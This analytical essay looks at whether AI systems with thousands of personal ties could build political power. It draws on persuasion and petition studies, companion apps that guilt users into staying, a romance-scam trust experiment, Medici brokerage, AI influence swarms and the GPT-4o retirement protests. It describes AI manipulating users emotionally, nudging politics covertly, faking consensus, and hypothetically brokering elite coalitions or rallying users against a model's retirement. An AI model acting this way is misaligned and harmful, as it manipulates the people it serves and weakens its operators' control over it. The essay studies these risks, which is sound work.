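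The hints also had little effect on people who received at least one, moving their opinions by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as the open conversation. A typical conversation with a hint contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income heard its arguments more than twice as often as others, but were no more persuaded.

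The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a hint in the day before the final survey, the effect of the hints rises to 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's 0.36. People who had trusted the chatbot beforehand shifted a little more than those who hadn't, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A few months of paid use isn't much of a friendship, so a stronger bond might have more influence. But regular contact seems to add little to an AI's power to persuade unless the AI argues its case openly.

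### Small favours

Getting people to act is different from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used conversations with an AI model to try to get British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average and increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

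The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Packing a conversation with facts was the best way to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. An AI with many ties may therefore not need to change anyone's mind. Its operator can use it to find the people among 10,000 who already agree, and prompt them to act.

The effect was weaker when the favour took more work. Participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the petition's sponsor, and talking to the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average. This increase was no longer statistically clear when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

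In their comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

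Companion apps often ask users for a smaller favour, to stay a few minutes longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 1,200 conversations, GPT-4o played a user who chatted briefly and then said it was leaving. The apps responded to 37 per cent of these farewells with an emotional appeal, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for going so soon or hinting at something they would miss.

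In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such appeals increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally do very little after saying goodbye, so even a short extra exchange can be a large multiple. Participants stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The appeals also made people more likely to say they would leave the app or criticise it to others. A user who stays a few more minutes to argue may be less willing to go along with the app's later requests.

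### A week of building trust

A small study of romance scams tested whether building a relationship first makes people more willing to do a favour. In these scams, criminals befriend someone by text for weeks or months, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, asked volunteers to text two partners for at least 15 minutes each, every day for a week. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The 22 volunteers who finished trusted the AI more on average, and 46 per cent installed the app when the AI asked, compared with 18 per cent when the human did.

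With so few participants, those percentages mean 10 people against 4. Depending on how many people installed both apps, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between 3 and 18 per cent of the time. There are other problems too:

- Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew, for lack of time or interest. Those who stayed may have been unusually willing to go along with requests.
- The human partners had only six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, so they may have been much less skilled and motivated than real scammers.
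- The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. Some people may simply have found the second more useful.

The volunteers believed they were texting a person, so the result may also not apply when people know they are texting an AI. It does suggest that an attentive partner can earn some trust within a week without meeting the other person. Participants sent most of their messages to the AI, and one called it "a very good listener".

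Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. Insiders said cost was the main barrier to automating the work fully, because coerced labour was still cheaper than AI. The interviews ended in 2025 and AI prices have fallen since, so coerced labour may no longer be cheaper.

### Costly support under pressure

None of these experiments required anyone to take a serious risk. Installing an app takes a minute, and anyone who regrets it can delete the app.

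In romance scams, people will hand over tens of thousands of dollars to someone they know only from text messages, but they believe they are making a profitable investment. Someone who supports another person under pressure knows they may lose by it, and does it anyway despite threats or better offers from others. Scammers also treat large requests differently from friendly conversation. According to the insiders, ordinary workers build the victim's trust, and then the most skilled staff take over to get the money.

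A close friend should have the biggest advantage over an AI when helping requires a large sacrifice. According to Dunbar, people are less willing to help those in each successive outer layer of their network. Suppose a close friend wants Maria to speak up for the tram. The friend once drove her mother to hospital and is risking their own job at Maria's company. Maria may feel she owes her friend something, and she can see that they are taking the same risk. Her AI assistant has no job to lose. It could offer her hours of free help or, if its operator is rich, money. But if Maria supports the tram only for what she gets in return, her employer can make her a better offer.

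Even thousands of friendly ties may be of little help in a political contest, as James Farley found when he stood against Roosevelt at the 1940 Democratic convention.

### How low the success rate can go

Having many relationships can make up for a low chance of getting help from each. Suppose someone has 150 relationships, and each person has a 30 per cent chance of helping when asked. If they ask everyone, they can expect 150 × 0.30 = 45 helpers. An AI with 10,000 relationships could expect the same number if each person had a 45 / 10,000, or 0.45 per cent, chance of helping. With 100,000 relationships, the chance would need to be 0.045 per cent, or about one in 2,200.

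The 30 per cent is only an illustration, and the real figure would depend on the favour. Nearly all of a person's 150 contacts might pass on a message, but perhaps only the closest five would risk their jobs. An AI with 10,000 ties would match those five if one in 2,000 did the same.

The table gives some idea of possible success rates by applying the results of Velez and colleagues, the petition experiments and the Facebook experiment to 10,000 people. It counts only people who acted or answered differently because of the AI or the message.

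| Request and method | Extra people out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Change sides on a basic income, after one open argument | about 2,100 |
| Sign a petition, after a seven-minute conversation | about 1,280 to 1,970 |
| Change sides on a basic income, after eight weeks of hints | about 100, possibly none |
| Vote, after seeing a message with friends' faces | about 39 |

Most of these are well above 45, but everyone except the Facebook users was taking part in a paid study. Outside a study, many people would ignore a chatbot that wanted to discuss a petition. If one person in 20 agreed to the conversation, the number of extra signatures would fall to between about 60 and 100. That is still more than 45, so for small favours the AI's large number of ties probably outweighs their weakness. There is no measured rate to put in the table for more demanding support. Counting helpers also leaves out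 whether they would act together.

### Rivals, fading effects and scandal

The calculation depends on three doubtful assumptions: that nobody else is competing for the same people, that the AI's influence lasts until it is needed, and that each relationship succeeds or fails separately.

If one operator can maintain 10,000 relationships, its competitors probably can too, and they may court the same people. This competition matters little for information, since Maria can hear about vacancies from three assistants. But she has only one vote, and she can't support both sides of a dispute at work. If three equally persuasive AIs court the same 10,000 people, and each person helps only one of them, each AI gets 15 of the 45 helpers. On a question with two sides, equally persuasive opponents could cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that in such contests power may go to the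 companies that supply the AI, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Rivals can also court someone's human friends, but they can't copy the history that friends of twenty years share.

The effect of a conversation fades, so the timing of a request matters. If people's willingness to help fades as fast as their opinions did in the longest follow-up, 45 helpers on the day of the conversation would become about seven after ten months. To have 45 left by then, the AI would need an initial success rate of about 3 per cent instead of 0.45 per cent. An operator who knows when it will need help can avoid most of this loss, because an AI can talk to all 10,000 people the evening before a vote. Repeating the conversation might also sustain the effect, but there is little evidence for that. Velez and colleagues ran weekly surveys and found no clear sign that the effect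 of the hints grew over the eight weeks.

Scandal is a different kind of problem because it can affect every relationship at once. Suppose you have 150 friends and a one in ten chance of falling out with each of them this year, independently of the others. You will probably lose about 15 and still have about 40 helpers. Now suppose an AI has a one in ten chance this year of a scandal that ends all its relationships. It will also have about 40 helpers on average, but it will end the year with either 45 or none. Its chance of avoiding such a scandal for ten years is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35 per cent.

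In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball. Like an update, such a change can reach every user at once. More careful manipulation is also risky. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people who received the hints were more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. The differences were small, about 0.12 to 0.14 points on five-point scales. These people did not use the chatbot noticeably less during the study, but the researchers were paying them to use it. A real scandal might therefore drive away some users and leave the most attached.

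Velez and colleagues point out that a company could persuade more people by raising politics more often or arguing more forcefully, but that either would make the effort easier to detect. An operator that pushes one user too hard may lose thousands of others if the conversation becomes public, whereas a person who asks too much of a friend usually loses only that friend.

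## Would thousands of separate relationships amount to a coalition?

If an AI finds 45 willing helpers among 10,000 people, it still has to get them to act at the same time. Suppose all 45 are Maria's colleagues, and their employer has warned staff not to support the tram line. Each would speak up at Friday's staff meeting if at least 20 others did, but not otherwise. The AI knows there are enough of them, but nobody will speak unless the colleagues know it too.

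### What a coalition needs

Members of a coalition have to know of one another. They also have to expect one another to act, because Maria takes a much bigger risk if she stands up alone. And they have to be able to make and enforce bargains. For example, the 45 might agree that nobody will make a separate deal with management, but that agreement is only worth something if anyone who breaks it ends up worse off.

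An AI that talks to each of them separately can easily tell Maria that 44 colleagues agree with her. Convincing her that they will stand up on Friday is harder, because the AI could tell her so whether or not it was true. A group chat would help more, because everyone could see who had promised and know that the others had seen it too. Colleagues can also enforce a bargain in ways an AI can't, because someone who lets Maria down on Friday has to face her on Monday. The worst the AI can do is stop helping that person.

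None of the AI's 10,000 ties connects one colleague to another. A coalition needs such ties, but not many of them. If all 45 colleagues knew one another, they would have 990 ties, and one well-attended lunch might create most of them.

### How the Medici won with a hub

Ties among members don't always help, however. In early fifteenth-century Florence, the banker Cosimo de' Medici led a party whose followers were tied to his family but had few ties to one another. It defeated the oligarchs, whose members had many ties to each other. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, studied marriages, business dealings, loans and friendships among 92 leading families to explain how Cosimo came to dominate the city. Families that married into the Medici had marriage ties to a median of only two other families, compared with 4.5 and 6.5 for two groups of leading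 families among the oligarchs.

The two sides confronted each other on 26 September 1434 (the article misprints the year as 1433). Rinaldo Albizzi, who led the oligarchs, told his supporters to bring their troops to a square and seize the government. Only some came. While Albizzi tried to get more, those who had come saw how few they were, and some drifted away. The Medici's supporters gathered at once to defend the city hall, although Cosimo and his brother were in exile in Venice. The oligarchs gave up without a battle.

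Padgett and Ansell argue that too many of the oligarchs had an equal claim to lead. Every family consulted its own relatives and heard conflicting advice. The Medici's followers depended on that one family for access to the rest of the elite and took instructions from it. So a hub can give people reason to expect one another to act, if they all know that the others will follow it.

The lack of ties among followers also protected the Medici from their own party. Padgett and Ansell say a "revolt of the colonels" requires colonels who trust one another, can coordinate without their boss, and can offer each other something better than they already get. The Medici's followers had little of this. The Medici married into old families from other parts of the city, with only 14 per cent of their marriages in their home quarter. But they did 59 per cent of their business in that quarter, much of it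 with newer families. The old and new families despised each other and rarely met.

An AI that keeps its conversations separate has the same protection without having to arrange it. But the Medici's ties were marriages, partnerships and jobs, which are hard to break, and their followers lived in one city where the leading families knew a great deal about each other. Maria can close an app, and she doesn't know who else uses it. The Medici network may also have been less star-shaped than a diagram suggests, because the list of supporters came mainly from the family's private letters and may leave out people who belonged to the party through someone else.

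According to Padgett and Ansell, the party grew up around Cosimo's family without his planning it, as the oligarchs shut other families out. He realised only late what he could do with it. A company could likewise build up thousands of relationships for commercial reasons and find a political use for them later.

### How many people does a ruler need?

The Medici party included 42 of the 215 families in the political elite. Another 41 supported the oligarchs, and most of the rest were neutral. Each "family" was a clan that shared a surname and typically had about nine households, so the party had far more than 42 members. But households in a clan usually stuck together, so a leader could have run the party in person without exceeding Dunbar's number. A leader with 150 relationships could have known three people in every Medicean clan and still had room for 24 others.

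Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), suggests that this is common. The theory describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate* is the set of people who have a say in choosing the leader. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* defines the *winning coalition* as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues argue that leaders who need a large coalition put more emphasis on effective public policy. A leader who depends on only a few people can reward each of them privately.

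Suppose a dictator needs 40 generals, ministers and business owners. That is fewer than the 50 people in Dunbar's affinity group, so the dictator can deal with each of them personally. An AI with 10,000 ties would gain nothing directly from the other 9,960. At the other extreme, a president who needs five million votes can't win them through friendship. Ties to 10,000 voters would cover 0.2 per cent of those votes, and ties to 150 would cover 0.003 per cent. Escaping the human limit makes the most difference in between, when someone has to win over perhaps 2,000 party delegates or shareholders one by one, though even then a rival with good aides can divide up the work.

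Extra ties could still help indirectly. Everyone in the selectorate is a possible member of the winning coalition, so someone with good relationships among 10,000 outsiders has plenty of possible replacements for a general who asks for too much, and the general may settle for less. This works only if the outsiders could do the general's job, and few people who talk to an AI are in command of troops.

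The figure of 40 is only an illustration, because a dictator's essential supporters are hard to count. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, questions whether its two main concepts are useful for autocracies where formal rules for changing leaders don't exist or don't matter. It also finds problems in how researchers measure the two groups. These problems are a serious objection to precise estimates, but they don't undermine the simpler point that some supporters matter far more than others.

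### An AI as adviser and broker

An AI might get around the shortage of important people by advising many of them at once. If all 215 of Florence's leading families had consulted the same AI, it could have spoken to every one of them in a single morning. Today, an AI might advise most of a country's ministers, senior officials and party donors. Suppose 60 of them privately want the leader to resign, and each believes that hardly anyone else does. An AI that shared notes across its conversations could identify all 60, then either introduce them to one another or keep them apart and negotiate with each separately.

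This is *brokerage*, or gaining influence by connecting people who have no other link. The Medici had it because they were the only link between parts of the elite. Most ministers and donors already know each other and can talk without an AI, so it would mainly be useful for connecting people who distrust each other or are afraid to speak first. They would also have to trust it with a dangerous secret. An official who suspects that the AI's operator shares notes with the leader won't admit to wanting the leader to resign.

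A broker also has to stay on good terms with both sides. Cosimo rarely gave a public speech and often answered requests with little more than a promise to look into them, so people with opposing interests could all believe he was on their side. An AI can be just as vague, but it leaves a written record. Two rivals who compared their chats could quickly find out that it had encouraged them both.

The idea that an AI will broker a coalition within a political elite is still a prediction. People who consult the same AI give it the access it would need, but the Medici had more than access to the Florentine elite.

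### Making a scattered public look organised

An AI could fake a coalition instead of building one. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) warns of swarms of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to how people respond, with little human supervision. By posting in different communities in different styles, a swarm could create a "synthetic consensus", the appearance that many independent people agree. Since people judge what is normal partly by what their peers think, some would then change their own views.

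Fake supporters can also draw in real ones. Imagine an online petition for the tram that circulates at a workplace with 100 employees. Ten of them would sign once they saw 10 names, and another 30 once they saw 20. Nobody wants to go first, so nobody signs. If someone adds 10 fake names, the first ten employees sign, which makes 20 names, and then the other 30 join. The 40 real names are now enough to satisfy everyone who signed, so the fake ones are no longer needed.

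The trick works for a petition because signing takes one click and the names are hard to check. It would have been useless to Albizzi, whose supporters could count the soldiers in the square. If people find out about the fakes too early, they may also suspect the real names. Schroeder and colleagues similarly note that people in online debates may dismiss real users as bots.

Researchers and officials have already observed parts of this. In September 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents to open networks of fake accounts and fill them with political posts. The agents handled every stage with minimal human involvement, according to American officials and security researchers, but the campaigns were crude. The following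 month, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used its models while posing as journalists and a think tank.

The effects on public opinion are mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms they describe depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward. They report that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But they expect AI to overcome the limits on cost and speed that held back such human-run operations. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they change what the public thinks.

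Simulations can't settle that question. *IO Factory* (2026) runs the same artificial society with and without a campaign to measure how much further the campaign moves simulated citizens towards its goal. This is a good way to compare tactics, but the citizens are software too. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) ranks operations by how independent they are of human direction. At the second level, people still largely direct the fake accounts, while at the fourth, the agents revise their own intermediate goals and divide tasks among themselves. The agents in the New York Times report needed little human direction, which puts them above the second level, but running crude accounts doesn't require the abilities of the fourth.

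### The protests over GPT-4o

The protests over GPT-4o are the best evidence so far of attached users acting together. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024, and many users came to love its warm, informal style. On 7 August 2025, the company replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 without warning. Many users protested in an online question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

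On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This time, protests did not save the model. Some business customers kept it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, when OpenAI removed it from every plan, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

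Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. That is nearly ten posts per account, so a fairly small group produced much of the activity. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement and then declined. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, while another asking OpenAI to release it for research had only 472. In February, about 30 people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices with hundreds of paper cranes.

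Attachment was only one of their motives. An earlier study of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found that 27 per cent expressed a personal bond with the model. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29 per cent users' rights and 28 per cent the lack of an equal substitute. Wu's percentages are provisional because GPT-4o mini sorted the posts and Wu has checked only part of its work.

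These users met some of the conditions for a coalition more fully than others. They found one another on X and on a petition site, because ChatGPT had given them no way to meet. Post counts and signatures showed each of them that others were acting. They could do little to enforce a boycott, since anyone could call for one and quietly keep paying. Some posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions as proof. At first they all wanted the same thing, so they didn't have to bargain. Over time, their demands shrank from restoring the model to releasing it for others to run, and finally to a promise not to delete it. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not responded.

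The size of the group probably helps explain why the first protest worked and the second didn't. In August 2025, OpenAI suddenly removed the model that had been ChatGPT's standard for 15 months. By January, most users had moved on. If 100 million people used ChatGPT on a typical day, 0.1 per cent would be 100,000 people, enough to matter to a small business but not much to OpenAI. Protesters answered that the 0.1 per cent figure was misleading, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and the system kept switching others to newer models. OpenAI also had stronger reasons to retire the model by then. Families had begun to sue the company in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that the model manipulated users emotionally.

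An OpenAI employee argued that GPT-4o had catered to people's preferences so well that it led them to resist its retirement, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. This is plausible in a weak sense, since a warm model makes people fond of it and people defend what they are fond of. But a product doesn't need plans of its own to inspire such a defence. Customers also protested when Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985. Nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4o put users in touch with one another or told them what to demand. A model that did so could skip the slowest part of organising a protest, which is finding people willing to act.

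### Who can end the relationships

OpenAI ended all of GPT-4o's relationships in ChatGPT by changing the product. When the Medici were exiled, they kept in touch with their supporters in Florence by sending secret orders from Venice. GPT-4o could not do the same because it ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and users could reach it only through the company.

An operator can also intervene in a relationship without openly ending it. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. A bond is most likely to matter in those conversations. Users noticed and complained, but they could judge which model they were talking to only from its replies.

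So the influence that comes from an AI's relationships belongs largely to its operator, as long as the operator keeps control of the model. The operator can keep users' notes, give them to a new model and ask the same people for the next favour. But users may cancel their subscriptions or refuse to trust the replacement. The reversal in August 2025 shows that such reactions can make a company change its decision, at least for six months.

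Preserving a model doesn't necessarily preserve its relationships. According to 量子位, Anthropic promised in November 2025 that, for as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights of every model it has released. Weights are the numbers that make a model work. Anthropic can keep that promise by storing a copy on a disk that no user can talk to. But once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take back the copies that people have downloaded. That is why some of GPT-4o's supporters asked OpenAI to publish that model's weights, and why the developers of the Chinese models behind the fake accounts in the New York Times report can't simply switch those campaigns off.
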